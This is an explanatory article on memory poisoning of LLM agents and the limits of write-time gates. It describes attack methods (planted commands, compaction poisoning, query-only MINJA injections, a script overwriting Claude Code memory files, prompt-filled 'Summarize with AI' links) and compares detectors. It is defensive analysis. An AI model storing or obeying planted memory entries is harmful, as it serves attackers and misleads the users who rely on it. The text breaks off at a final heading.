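# Detecting poisoned memory writes in LLM agents, and why checks at the moment of writing fail when malicious and legitimate writes look alike

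## How agents write to memory and how those writes are poisoned

A language model agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to work through tasks over many steps, with actions such as reading files and web pages, sending mail and running code. The model itself retains nothing after a session ends, so developers give agents persistent memory, which is text or records that the agent stores in one session and can use in later ones. For example, if a user mentions in March that she is vegetarian, the agent can take that into account when it suggests a restaurant in June. A memory write is any event that adds or changes an entry in this memory.

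Memory poisoning means planting an entry in an agent's memory that will later serve the attacker. The entry may be a false fact, a doctored procedure, or a preference that the user never had. One defense is a write gate, a check that accepts, rejects or holds a candidate entry before the system stores it. The gate's effectiveness depends on the evidence available at that moment, which in turn depends on how the entry was created.

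### One entry, from conversation to action

*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory system whose steps are fairly typical. Suppose the user writes that she eats neither meat nor dairy, and the assistant replies. The system sends both messages to an LLM, along with a running summary of the conversation and the ten messages before them. The LLM returns a list of short candidate facts, such as "vegetarian, avoids dairy".

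The system then uses embeddings to find existing entries similar to the candidate. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a separate model computes from a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common measure of how close two embeddings are, treating them as vectors a and b, is the cosine similarity (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which approaches 1 as the vectors come to point the same way. Mem0 fetches the ten entries nearest to the candidate and shows them to the LLM, which picks one of four operations: add the fact as a new entry, update an old entry with it, delete an old entry that it contradicts, or do nothing. A false candidate can therefore cause the LLM to delete a true entry.

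Weeks later, the user asks for dinner ideas. The system computes an embedding of her question, retrieves the closest entries and puts them into the model's context, the text the model reads before it responds. The old remark then affects the answer, or the grocery order if the agent can place one.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, write the cycle in two lines. With M for the memory, U for the input in the first session and U′ for the input in a later one:

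M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

W is the writing step, R is retrieval, and G is the model that generates the response y. The input U is a pair (q, d), where q is the user's request and d is any document, web page or email that comes with it. W receives both, so an attacker who can influence d can influence what is written to M without accessing the store directly or talking to the agent.

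### What triggers a write

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 with "saved memories", which the model wrote mainly when given a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company added a background process in April 2025 that curates memory from the chat history without being asked, and began rolling out a more capable version in June 2026. The possible sources have also expanded. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists files and connected apps such as Gmail, and other people write most of the email a user receives.

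Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, sort writes into four channels, according to what sets off the write and what decides its content:

- **Explicit instruction.** An instruction to remember something does both jobs. The agent stores what the instruction dictates.
- **System prompt.** The developer's standing instructions tell the model to save, say, anything relevant. Incoming content sets off the write and the model judges what qualifies.
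- **Compaction.** The context fills up or the session ends, and the agent condenses the history into a summary that it keeps.
- **Experience to procedure.** The agent turns a finished task into a skill, a stored set of steps that it loads when a similar task comes up.

In the explicit channel, a "remember this" on a web page can set off the same write as one from the user, because the model receives user messages, web pages and tool outputs as one sequence of tokens with no firm line between instructions and data. In the other channels, the model chooses the content, and it is hard to tell from a summary of ten sources which one contributed which line.

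### Poisoning and prompt injection

Many routes into memory begin with prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content that the model reads, and the model follows them as though the user had given them. Ordinary prompt injection works only while the hostile text is in the context, so the attacker has to reach the agent again in each new session. A poisoned memory entry has to be written only once, because the agent can retrieve it in later sessions.

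Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, embedded a rule in otherwise harmless quiz material (text, images or PDFs). They measured separately how often two agents, OpenClaw and Anthropic's Claude Code, wrote the rule to memory and how often the agents later leaked private data during office tasks such as creating a calendar event. On average, OpenClaw stored the rule in 73.7% of trials and Claude Code in 66.9%. With the model Qwen3-Max, Claude Code leaked data in only 6.4% of trials during the session in which it read the source, so monitoring that session for bad behavior would have revealed very little. In a fresh session, it leaked data in 70.0% of trials. This figure must describe sessions that started with the rule in memory, because the rule reached memory in only 61.7% of all attempts.

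A prompt injection usually has to contain a command, whereas a poisoned memory entry can be a plain statement. In one example from Pulipaka and colleagues, a marketing page leads an assistant to remember that the user prefers Brand X drinks. Nothing in the wording of this preference entry is hostile. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported on planted recommendations.

Such an attack succeeds only if the system writes the entry, a later request retrieves it, and the model then acts on it. The entry may lie dormant between these steps.

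### Six classes of attack

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark covering six classes of memory poisoning, and ran it on OpenClaw and on HERMES, a Nous Research agent that also creates skills. In each of 3,240 attack cases, they planted one item in material the agent read during a task, inspected the agent's memory afterwards, and made a related request in a new session. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent wrote the planted item to memory and, among those, the share in which the item then affected the agent's behavior.

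| Class | What the attacker supplies | Signal | Written: OpenClaw / HERMES | Then followed: OpenClaw / HERMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command insertion | Outside text that tells the agent to remember something | Strong | 18% / 43% | 44% / 86% |
| Conditional command insertion | A command that takes effect once the user gives an ordinary "yes" | Strong | 68% / 76% | 14% / 93% |
| Salience-driven compaction poisoning | One claim, repeated so that the summary keeps it | Strong | 45% / 85% | 11% / 70% |
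| Policy-conformant fact injection | A false statement in the style of ordinary knowledge | Weak | 8% / 65% | 6% / 42% |
| False precedent insertion | A made-up record of a past success | Weak | 32% / 73% | 12% / 35% |
| Skill-procedure insertion | A task whose recorded steps include a harmful one | Weak | no such channel / 58% | no such channel / 62% |

Strong-signal attacks leave recognizable patterns in the raw text. Weak-signal attacks, which read like legitimate facts, precedents or work steps, matter most for a write gate.

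Multiplying the two shares gives the share of planted items that end up changing the agent's behavior. For false statements written in the style of ordinary knowledge, that is about 27% on HERMES and 0.5% on OpenClaw. HERMES saves more freely and loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw looks entries up only when the agent calls a search tool. Saving freely and loading memory automatically make memory more useful on long tasks, but they also help the attacker. Both agents ran on a single model, GPT-OSS-120B, and the percentages may well differ on other models.

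### What the attacker needs

Early work assumed that the attacker had direct access to the agent's memory store. In AgentPoison, an attack from 2024, the attacker plants poisoned records there. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack's success rate is above 80% with poisoned records making up less than 0.1% of the total.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, dropped that assumption. Their attack, MINJA, uses only ordinary queries. It targets agents that store past queries with the reasoning that answered them and show similar records to the model as worked examples. The attacker asks about a victim, such as a patient in a hospital database, and adds a pretext for consulting another patient's record instead. The agent produces the faulty reasoning itself,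 and the system stores it. Over successive queries the attacker shortens the pretext until it is gone, so that the stored record pairs an innocent-looking question with the wrong reasoning. The agent retrieves this record when a user later asks a genuine question about that patient. Across medical, shopping and question-answering agents, MINJA planted its records in 98.2% of attempts on average and produced the wrong reasoning in 76.8% of later queries about the victim.

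The setting favors the attacker, though, because all users share one memory and the stores start out empty or with four records. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of benign queries from 25 to 100, attack success on one hospital dataset fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but it stayed above 80% on a second hospital dataset and a shopping task. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports a steeper drop. With six legitimate entries already in the store, success fell from 62% to about 6% on GPT-4o-mini and from 53% to zero on Llama-3.1-8B. It rose again to 38% and 27% when the agent retrieved ten entries per query instead of three, which is nearly every entry in a store that small.

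It is hard to tell from these results how MINJA would fare in a working hospital. Sunil and colleagues tested one pair of patients and gave the attacker two to four preparatory queries, where Dong and colleagues used fifteen. They also matched queries by edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one string into another, rather than by embeddings. Still, both sets of experiments suggest that legitimate entries compete with planted ones to be retrieved, so an attack can fail even after the poisoned record is written.

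An attacker may not need to address the agent. Pulipaka and colleagues let the attacker influence only a document that the assistant reads, and assistants still stored the fabricated memories in up to 99.8% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 95% on Kimi-K2.6. Models differed widely, though, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 memories aimed at agent actions. In conversational tests where a separate memory manager handled retrieval, the full attack, from document to changed behavior, worked 41.0% to 73.9% of the time.

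### MemoryTrap

Security researchers at Cisco poisoned the memory of a shipping product, Claude Code. They had the agent set up a software repository, and it offered to install the packages the project needed. Once the user approved, an installation script in the project ran, as such scripts routinely do, and overwrote the agent's memory files for every project along with a global configuration file. The version of Claude Code they tested loaded the first 200 lines of each memory file into the system prompt, which the model treats as authoritative. The researchers then asked the poisoned agent where to keep an API key, a secret credential for an online service. It recommended a source file that goes into the shared repository and gave no warning.

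One of the researchers calls the method MemoryTrap in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* and places it under memory and context poisoning, a category in the security nonprofit's list of agent risks. Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt. This gives a poisoned memory file less authority, but a script can still write one. According to Cisco, Anthropic also held that a script running as the user counts as the user, and that users are responsible for vetting the packages they bring in.

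### Where a write gate sits

A gate on the agent's own writes would not have helped against MemoryTrap, because the script wrote directly to the files. For writes that do pass through the agent, the gate belongs after an entry is proposed and before it is stored. According to Dash and colleagues, agents typically have no check at that point. If the model writes through a memory tool, the gate can examine the tool call. If a separate manager such as Mem0 does the writing, the gate receives the manager's rewording of the hostile text, possibly after the assistant has replied.

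Checks can also run after the write. Lin and colleagues divide the memory life cycle into writing, storing, retrieving, executing, sharing and forgetting, and find that defenses are most concentrated at retrieval. A check at retrieval can compare an entry with the user's new request and with related entries. A check at the moment of action can compare a concrete step, such as a payment or an upload, with what the user has permitted. A write gate has only the candidate text, the conversation around it and the current contents of memory, because the later request and action don't exist yet. But rejecting an entry at the write keeps it out of every later session and summary, whereas checks at retrieval or action have to succeed each time the entry comes up.

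### Counting a gate's errors

Four rates describe how a gate performs. Take an invented month in which an agent proposes 10,000 writes, 100 of them malicious:

| | Malicious | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate flags the write | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Gate lets it pass | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of malicious writes that the gate flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate writes that it flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged writes that are malicious, here 80 of 278, or about 29%. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all writes that are malicious. If 10 of the 10,000 writes were malicious instead of 100, the same gate would flag about 8 malicious writes and 200 legitimate ones, and precision would fall to roughly 4%.

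The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker intended. If 20 of 100 poisoned entries slip through and the agent later retrieves and follows half of them, the rate is 10%. Published attack success rates often measure something else. In MPBench, it is the share of planted items that the agent wrote to memory, whatever happened afterwards. For the InjecMEM attack, Lin and colleagues report 76.6% among cases in which the system retrieved the poisoned entry and 35.6% for retrieval and success together.

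## What makes a planted preference different from a real one

To count a gate's errors, someone has to know which writes were malicious. For a stored preference, this can be hard to establish even by reading the entry afterwards. Suppose an assistant's memory contains the line "User prefers Acme Travel for bookings". The line would be the same whether the user typed it herself or Acme arranged for the assistant to store it.

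### The same entry by five routes

| How the entry came about | Malicious? | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The user typed that she likes booking with Acme | No | Her own message, sent from her own account |
| The agent read the claim on a web page where Acme had planted it | Yes | The page itself, and a record that the agent read it just before the write |
| The user clicked a link on Acme's blog, which opened her assistant with a prompt already filled in | Yes | The address of the link, which contains the prompt |
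| The user pasted a newsletter passage that contained the claim | Yes, if the newsletter's author planted it for assistants to store; no, if she pasted it because she agrees | The original newsletter, and her own word |
| The agent inferred it from her past bookings | No, though it may be wrong | The booking records, and her own word |

A planted preference can be hard to spot even when it comes from a web page and the user never mentioned Acme, because agents often reword what they read. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) points out that a note made this way reads like the agent's own benign memory. Nor does coming from a web page prove that an entry is malicious. If the page is her employer's travel policy and requires staff to book through Acme, the agent has good reason to store a similar entry.

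The newsletter is harder. Say the user pastes a passage from it and asks for a packing list, and the passage includes a first-person sentence about always booking with Acme. The sentence then reaches the assistant in a message the user really sent. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) presents a benchmark of simulated users that includes cases where an attacker plants a claim in an outside document and the user later pastes part of it into the conversation. The paper tests a filter that accepts whatever comes through the user's channel and rejects everything else. Attacks got past it 4.8% of the time when the claim came directly from outside content, and 43.6% when the user had pasted it. The paper's own system, which also considers the interaction history, did slightly worse on the direct attacks (7.0%) and much better on the pasted ones (17.5%). The episodes are synthetic, so the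 percentages are weak evidence about real newsletters, but the gap shows that an origin label (a record of the channel an entry came from) helps much less when the user pastes the attacker's text.

The agent may have drawn the wrong conclusion from the bookings. Perhaps her employer requires Acme, or Acme happened to be cheapest four times in a row. An inference the agent made itself can also rest on tainted data, if an earlier planted entry influenced those bookings.

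Let w be a write and o(w) everything that a particular gate can read about it. Two writes w₁ and w₂ look alike to that gate if o(w₁) = o(w₂). In practice, the attacker only needs planted and real writes to produce the same evidence about equally often. Since the definition depends on what the gate can read, adding evidence can separate writes that looked alike before.

A gate that checks only the entry's text cannot distinguish any of the five routes. If it also has a record of the channel the content came through, it can distinguish the web page and the booking history from the rest, but the typed remark, the clicked link and the pasted passage all still arrive as messages from the user. A log of the links she has opened would distinguish the clicked link as well. The typed remark and the pasted passage may still look alike if nothing marks the passage as pasted.

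### Five questions about a write

It helps to keep five questions apart:

1. What is the content of the entry?
2. Is it true?
3. Who caused the write?
4. Did the user want it kept?
5. What will it change later?

A reader can answer the first question from the text alone, since the Acme entry plainly concerns travel bookings and favors one agency. The text gives at most hints about the other four.

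Whether an entry is true doesn't determine whether it is malicious. If the user is already a loyal Acme customer when Acme plants the entry, the entry is true, but the write is still an attack, even if it does her little harm. The agent may also draw a false conclusion from her bookings without any attacker being involved. Whether a write is malicious depends mostly on who caused it and whether the user wanted it, and neither can be determined from the wording. Even the words "User asked me to remember" aren't reliable evidence, because an attacker can plant them too.

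Two audits of ChatGPT suggest that checking whether the user asked the assistant to remember anything would be a poor way to settle the fourth question. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind MPBench) examined 2,050 memory entries from people who had donated their chat histories, and found an explicit request behind only 84 of them, about 4%. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) studied 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found that ChatGPT had made over 95% of its memory entries without a command from the user. Both studies looked for requests by matching phrases such as "remember this", so they will have missed some that users worded differently. But even if the first study missed half of the real requests, more than nine in ten entries would have come without one. This seems at odds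 with OpenAI's description of saved memories as dependent on strong cues, and it means that honest writes normally lack a request.

Support in the user's own words is a somewhat better sign that a preference is real, but some honest entries lack it too. When Dash, Wu and colleagues had a language model compare memories with each user's full history, it rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some ratings were low because the user had uploaded a file that the rating model could not see. Others were low because the memory went beyond what the user had said, as when one person asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana. That inference is probably right, and it is the same kind of inference as concluding from four bookings that a user prefers Acme.

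The fifth question concerns events that have not happened yet. The Acme entry does nothing while the user is asking about tax forms. Pulipaka and colleagues measured how much the topic of a later request matters for planted entries meant to change an assistant's conversation. When the request was on a related topic, a memory manager retrieved the entry 90% to 95% of the time, and the entry, once retrieved, influenced 42% to 85% of conversations, depending on the model. When the request was unrelated, the manager retrieved the entry 3% to 8% of the time, and retrieved entries influenced 0% to 6% of conversations. The consequences also depend on what the agent can do. An assistant that only drafts itineraries will mention Acme first, but one with a payment card may book with Acme and never show the user the alternatives.

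### Why preferences are harder than facts

If an entry reads "Acme Travel's office closes at six", a gate could in principle look up the opening hours. Some dangerous entries can be checked in the same way. In an example from Dash and colleagues' work on MPBench, a planted document describes re-entering Wi-Fi credentials at an outside address as standard procedure. Nothing in the wording reveals the attack, but a careful system could ask the IT department what the real procedure is.

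Whether "User prefers Acme Travel" is true depends only on the user, so there is no outside authority to check it against. Acme's prices and reviews are irrelevant, since people often prefer worse agencies. Under Hossain and colleagues' definition, an update is legitimate only if the user's intended preference has really changed, which neither an agent nor a gate can observe directly. In their study of 40 real people over two to three weeks, they had the participants label the preferences that the assistant had extracted about them.

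The line between facts and preferences is not always clear. A medical record might confirm a fact like "User is allergic to nuts," but the agent usually can't access one, so in practice it has to rely on the user, as it does for preferences. Still, some independent record usually exists for facts of this kind.

A gate can compare a new entry with the user's past behavior, but a contradiction doesn't prove that the entry was planted, because people change their minds. Hossain and colleagues describe an agent that has recorded a user's liking for detailed technical explanations. In week six, it reads a sentence saying that she now wants short summaries with no code. She may have moved into management, she may want brevity in one kind of meeting and depth in another, or she may be making a sarcastic remark after a long answer. The sentence may also come from an attacker's text in a document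 that the agent retrieved. They argue that all four cases produce the same evidence within that single turn, and they call the problem preference-authenticity ambiguity. A rule that rejects whatever contradicts the past would stop the attack, but it would also stop the agent from recording real changes in her preferences.

Preferences also have a scope, which short entries tend to omit. The user may want Acme only for work trips, or only for next month's trip to Lisbon, but "User prefers Acme Travel for bookings" applies to every booking indefinitely. Memory systems can make this mistake without an attacker. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT turned temporary health complaints into permanent diagnostic traits. So a recorded preference that is broader than anything the user has expressed is only weak evidence of an attack.

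A planted preference may even become real. If the assistant books with Acme for a year and the trips go well, the user might sincerely say she prefers Acme when asked. Her answer would be correct about the present, but it wouldn't show how the entry got into memory.

### Microsoft's study of links that plant preferences

Companies already use links to plant preferences. In February 2026, Microsoft's Defender security researchers published an investigation into what they call AI Recommendation Poisoning. Over 60 days, they reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found about 50 distinct prompts ("over 50" in Microsoft's summary) meant to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services, marketing and recipe sites.

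Several assistants, including Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok, accept links that contain a prompt and open the assistant with that text already in the input field. A company can put such a link behind a button labeled "Summarize with AI". The prompt asks for a summary of the page, as the user expects, but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. According to Microsoft, the click is enough to run the prompt. Its researchers illustrated this with a fictional productivity website, which then appeared in the assistant's stored memories as a trusted source.

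The click shows that the user wanted a summary, but it doesn't show that she wanted the memory. She did not write the request for the memory, although it reached the assistant as her message. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Finds “Summarize with AI” Prompts Manipulating Chatbot Recommendations* (2026), an AI system cannot distinguish genuine preferences from those that third parties inject.

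Every sender in the study was a real business rather than a hacker or scammer, and one was a security vendor, so checking senders' reputations would not have caught much. Most of the prompts that Microsoft reproduces are brief requests to treat a site as an authority, but the most aggressive were written to store whole passages of marketing copy with product features. Microsoft traced the trend to freely available tools, particularly a software package called CiteMET, and found such tools marketed as a "growth hack" for visibility in AI answers. Many of these sites host comments and forums, and Microsoft also worries that an assistant that has learned to trust a site may trust what strangers post there.

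For organizations that want to know whether they have been exposed, Microsoft suggests looking for links to AI assistants whose prompts contain any of these terms:

- remember
- trusted source
- in future conversations
- authoritative source
- cite or citation

Microsoft supplies queries for searching email, Teams messages and records of clicked links. The search is sensible because links rarely both open an assistant and tell it to remember a company. But the evidence is in the link. The resulting memory entry, "User prefers Acme Travel for bookings", contains none of the listed search terms, so a gate that sees only the entry can't use them to detect the attack. The terms would also work poorly on ordinary messages, because they could match instructions that users legitimately store, such as Microsoft's own example of a request to cite sources when summarizing research.

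Microsoft observed attempts, but it does not report how many people clicked the links, how many memories changed, or how many later recommendations changed as a result. It says only that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behavior in Copilot that others had reported earlier. Its most vivid example of harm, a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider on a poisoned recommendation, is hypothetical. The figure of 50 prompts also gives no base rate without the total number of links reviewed. Microsoft reports that every prompt contained a phrase such as "remember", but this may partly reflect how the researchers searched.

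These limits are easy to overlook. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, misreports the 50 prompts as "over 50 companies" and classifies the harm as realized because Microsoft had tracked actual attempts.

### Do brands and money give a planted preference away?

An attacker has to gain something from a planted preference, and that gain might be visible in the text. For example, the Acme entry favors Acme, and a false payment rule favors whoever receives the money. If so, a gate could let most preferences through and stop those that favor a third party or involve payments.

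Attackers do plant such entries. Pulipaka and colleagues found commercial manipulation to be among the easiest goals to plant, easier than made-up personal attributes or data theft. But real users store the same things. In the study by Dash, Wu and colleagues, 52% of ChatGPT's memories contained something about the user's mental states, and 73% of those, or roughly 38% of all memories, recorded desires, a category that covers preferences, wishes and goals. Many of these will have nothing to do with companies, but some must, and developers want assistants to remember specific products. When OpenAI demonstrated its improved memory in June 2026, the assistant in its example remembered a user's Sony camera and underwater housing by model, and recommended a particular accessory from a named manufacturer. Instructions about money are no more suspicious, since a freelancer might well tell her assistant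 to put all travel on the business card, or to pay a certain supplier as soon as the invoice arrives.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 10,000 writes are malicious, and that 80 of the malicious writes favor a named company but only 5% of the legitimate ones do. A gate that flags every write favoring a named company would catch 80 planted preferences and 495 real ones, so its precision would be about 14%. This feature therefore raises the probability that a write is planted from 1% to about 14%, and precision would be even lower if malicious writes were rarer.

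The rule also misses planted preferences that involve neither a brand nor a payment. In another example from the MPBench group, a web page leads the agent to store that the user prefers to skip two-factor authentication, the extra confirmation step at login. A developer could add security settings, then file sharing, then contacts to the list of suspicious subjects, but each addition would flag more of the entries that make an assistant useful.

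An entry's subject matter is better evidence on the fifth question, what the entry will change later. A false payment rule can do more damage than a false preference for window seats, whoever wrote it, so there is good reason to require more evidence before storing any payment rule. The same requirement would then apply to the user's real payment rules.

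## Screening the text of a write with rules, classifiers and language models

Content screening, the simplest kind of write gate, checks only the text of a candidate entry. It needs no record of the entry's source or the user's past behavior, so developers can add it to almost any memory system. Good versions catch most planted commands but do much worse on planted statements. In one test, a gate that performs well on commands stopped none of 360 false but ordinary-sounding entries.

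### What the checks look for

Pattern rules search for fixed words and phrases. Dash and colleagues list typical ones from attacks that tell an agent to store something: verbs such as "remember" and "save", commands such as "add to memory", openings such as "the user prefers", and references to the future such as "always" and "from now on". Rules are fast and easy to explain, but honest entries contain the same phrases. Assistants also write "the user prefers" when they record genuine preferences, so a gate can hardly block it. One compromise is to treat some patterns as more serious than others. The keyword filter in *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) rejects an entry that tries to override the agent's instructions, and quarantines one that only dictates future behavior unconditionally, which keeps it out of use. As with the links that Microsoft studied, though, the agent's rewording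 may remove the telltale phrases before the gate receives the entry.

Secret detectors look for strings shaped like passwords, API keys or payment card numbers. Card numbers include a check digit, so the detector can check a match with a short calculation. They are mainly meant to keep private data out of memory, but also catch attacks that happen to contain such strings. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes an open-source tool that combines secret detection with checks for injection patterns and screens every read and write. The sample policy in PyPI's *agent memory guard* blocks entries with signs of prompt injection, redacts secrets, blocks changes to protected fields and quarantines entries of unusual size. An entry stating a preference for Acme in short, polite wording would pass all four rules.

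Classifiers are usually small language models trained on labeled examples of attacks and harmless text. They can recognize wordings that nobody thought to list, but they can also learn to react to words that are common in attacks, whatever the sentence means.

A language-model judge is a general-purpose model prompted to assess whether an entry is safe to store. Pan and colleagues tested one that checks whether the entry seems trustworthy, tries to override instructions, fits the task and belongs in long-term memory. It has no access to the user's later queries, and neither does the judge in *MemPoison* (2026). In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), a similar judge screens entries at retrieval for embedded instructions and outside claims that it can't verify. It keeps instructions from trusted sources and discards others, so its decision depends on more than the text.

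### Adding weak signals into a score

A gate can also combine several weak signals. Faizan, in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, an August 2026 post for the security company Forcepoint, proposes a risk score for each candidate entry:

| Signal | Points |
|---|---|
| Phrases meant to last, such as "from now on" or "remember this" | 30 |
| A contact, web domain or vendor new to the organization | 30 |
| Contradiction with a stored entry | 40 |
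| A sensitive subject, such as payments or vendor information | 20 |

The source's reputation counts too, though Faizan assigns it no points. The gate can reject a high-scoring entry, quarantine it, mark it as untrusted or ask the user to confirm it. It always holds contradictions for confirmation.

Suppose the user's organization has never dealt with Acme. A planted preference for Acme and a real one would both score 50, because the vendor is new and the subject is sensitive. If an earlier entry names a different travel agency, both would score 90. The scores could differ only if the two preferences came from sources with different reputations.

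In Faizan's demonstration code, an entry's score depends heavily on its wording. The code uses a simpler scheme, which adds 25 points for each of four patterns (claims of authority, words such as "provider" or "booking", web domains, and urgency) and 25 more if the user hasn't confirmed the entry. The agent refuses to use entries that score 50 or more. "User prefers Acme Travel for bookings" matches none of the patterns, so a planted version scores 25 for being unconfirmed and passes. An entry that names the Corporate Travel Portal as the official travel provider, which is Faizan's own example of an existing memory, scores 50 even after the user has confirmed it, so the agent refuses to use it. Faizan offers the code as an illustration and reports no detection rates for either scheme. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* adds that scoring makes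 attacks harder but doesn't change how much an agent trusts an entry that gets through.

Sunil and colleagues measured a gate that stores only entries with high trust scores. Their agent answers questions about hospital patients by writing database code. A guard model rates each candidate entry for the safety of its code, its relevance to the question and its agreement with the right answer. The gate then adjusts the rating, for instance if the text matches patterns for redirecting one patient's records to another's, and the result is a trust score between 0 and 1.

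They sent 101 poisoned queries to two versions of the system. With GPT-4o-mini, the gate scored all 23 candidate entries at 0.4 or below and rejected them, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it scored 69 of 151 candidates at 0.4 or below and rejected them. It stored the other 82, all with a perfect score of 1.0, and 54 of those were poisoned.

Sunil and colleagues conclude that such a gate needs a carefully calibrated threshold, but any threshold above 0.4 would have led to the same two results, an empty memory with one model and a memory that was two-thirds poison with the other. No threshold could have separated the 54 poisoned entries from the 28 harmless ones, because they all had the same score. The problem seems to be the score itself, which, as the paper also suggests, mostly reflected the model's confidence. The gate also had an advantage that a real one would lack, because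 it could check answers against the dataset's labels.

### Injection detectors on memory poisoning

Dash and colleagues tested four existing defenses against prompt injection on their benchmark, MPBench. PIGuard and CommandSans are small trained models, DataFilter is a mid-sized one, and PromptArmor uses a large general model as a judge. The researchers then retrained or adapted three of the defenses for memory poisoning. Where the table gives two figures, the second was measured after that retraining or adaptation.

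| Detector | Recall, all attacks | Recall, strong-signal | Recall, weak-signal | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3% → 47.7% | 51.7% → 48.3% | 18.3% → 46.7% | 0.3% → 5.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% → 61.0% | 68.3% → 72.8% | 28.3% → 43.3% | 45.0% → 8.7% |
| PromptArmor | 67.7% → 61.6% | 84.4% → 74.5% | 42.5% → 42.3% | 1.0% → 2.7% |

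PromptArmor did best, but it still missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks, which read like legitimate content. In a month with 10,000 writes, 100 of them malicious, it would flag about 68 malicious writes and 99 legitimate ones, for a precision of about 41%. The retrained PIGuard would flag about 48 malicious writes and 528 legitimate ones, for a precision of about 8%.

Dash and colleagues find no meaningful improvement from retraining and suspect a structural weakness. I think this is slightly too strong for PIGuard, whose recall on weak-signal attacks rose from 18.3% to 46.7% with retraining.

 

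A classifier can evidently learn something from these texts. But a language model wrote the benchmark's examples from templates, so PIGuard may have learned the templates' style rather than features that real attacks share.

### Karunanidhi's screening benchmark

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested content screening in more detail, using Aegis, an open-source memory system from Karunanidhi's own company. Aegis screens each write in up to four stages and flags an entry if any stage does:

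1. Input validation checks the entry's length, structure and encoding.
2. A secrets detector looks for personal data, passwords, API keys and card numbers.
3. Injection rules look for text that overrides instructions, gives the model a new role or tries to send data out.
4. An optional language model classifies the entry. It runs only on some writes, such as those from untrusted sources or to shared memory, and rejects an entry if its confidence is at least 0.8.

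The benchmark compares ten systems on five collections of text. One has 263 direct injections, which address the model openly, and another has 250 indirect injections, which reach an agent through its tools. The other three are harmless: 750 everyday instructions, 750 synthetic memory entries, and NotInject, a set of 339 sentences full of words common in attacks.

| System | Recall: direct | Recall: indirect | False positives: NotInject | False positives: instructions | False positives: memory entries |
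|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Simple keyword patterns | 14.4% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| ProtectAI DeBERTa v2 | 41.4% | 66.0% | 42.8% | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| LLM Guard | 41.4% | 65.6% | 42.8% | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 22.8% | 0% | 6.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 82.9% | 67.2% | 4.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 75.7% | 93.2% | 3.5% | 0% | 0% |
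| Aegis, stages 1–3 | 14.4% | 62.0% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Aegis, all stages, GPT-4o-mini | 67.7% | 74.4% | 3.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Aegis, all stages, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.1% | 83.2% | 3.5% | 0.1% | 0% |

ProtectAI's detector and LLM Guard flagged 42.8% of NotInject, so a user who often discusses security could lose many harmless entries. NotInject is a stress test, though, and the same detectors flagged only about 4% of ordinary text. Even 4% is a lot for a write gate. If 100 of 10,000 writes were indirect injections, ProtectAI's detector would catch 66 of them and flag nearly 400 legitimate writes. The full Aegis pipeline with Claude Haiku 4.5 would catch about 83 injections and flag about 10 legitimate writes.

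The paper's abstract reports 83.2% recall and a 1.5% false positive rate, but these figures come from different configurations. The full pipeline reaches 83.2% recall and flags 3.5% of NotInject. The first three stages alone have the 1.5% false positive rate, and they catch 62.0% of indirect injections.

When Karunanidhi added the stages one at a time, all 155 detections behind that 62.0% came from the secrets detector, which flagged strings shaped like credentials in attacks meant to steal data. The injection rules added none. On direct injections, the first three stages did no better than simple keyword patterns. They are fast enough to run on every write, though, taking tens of microseconds per entry compared with about 200 milliseconds for the small trained models. Claude Haiku 4.5 on its own was at least as accurate as the full pipeline on all five measures.

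### The test with 360 false statements

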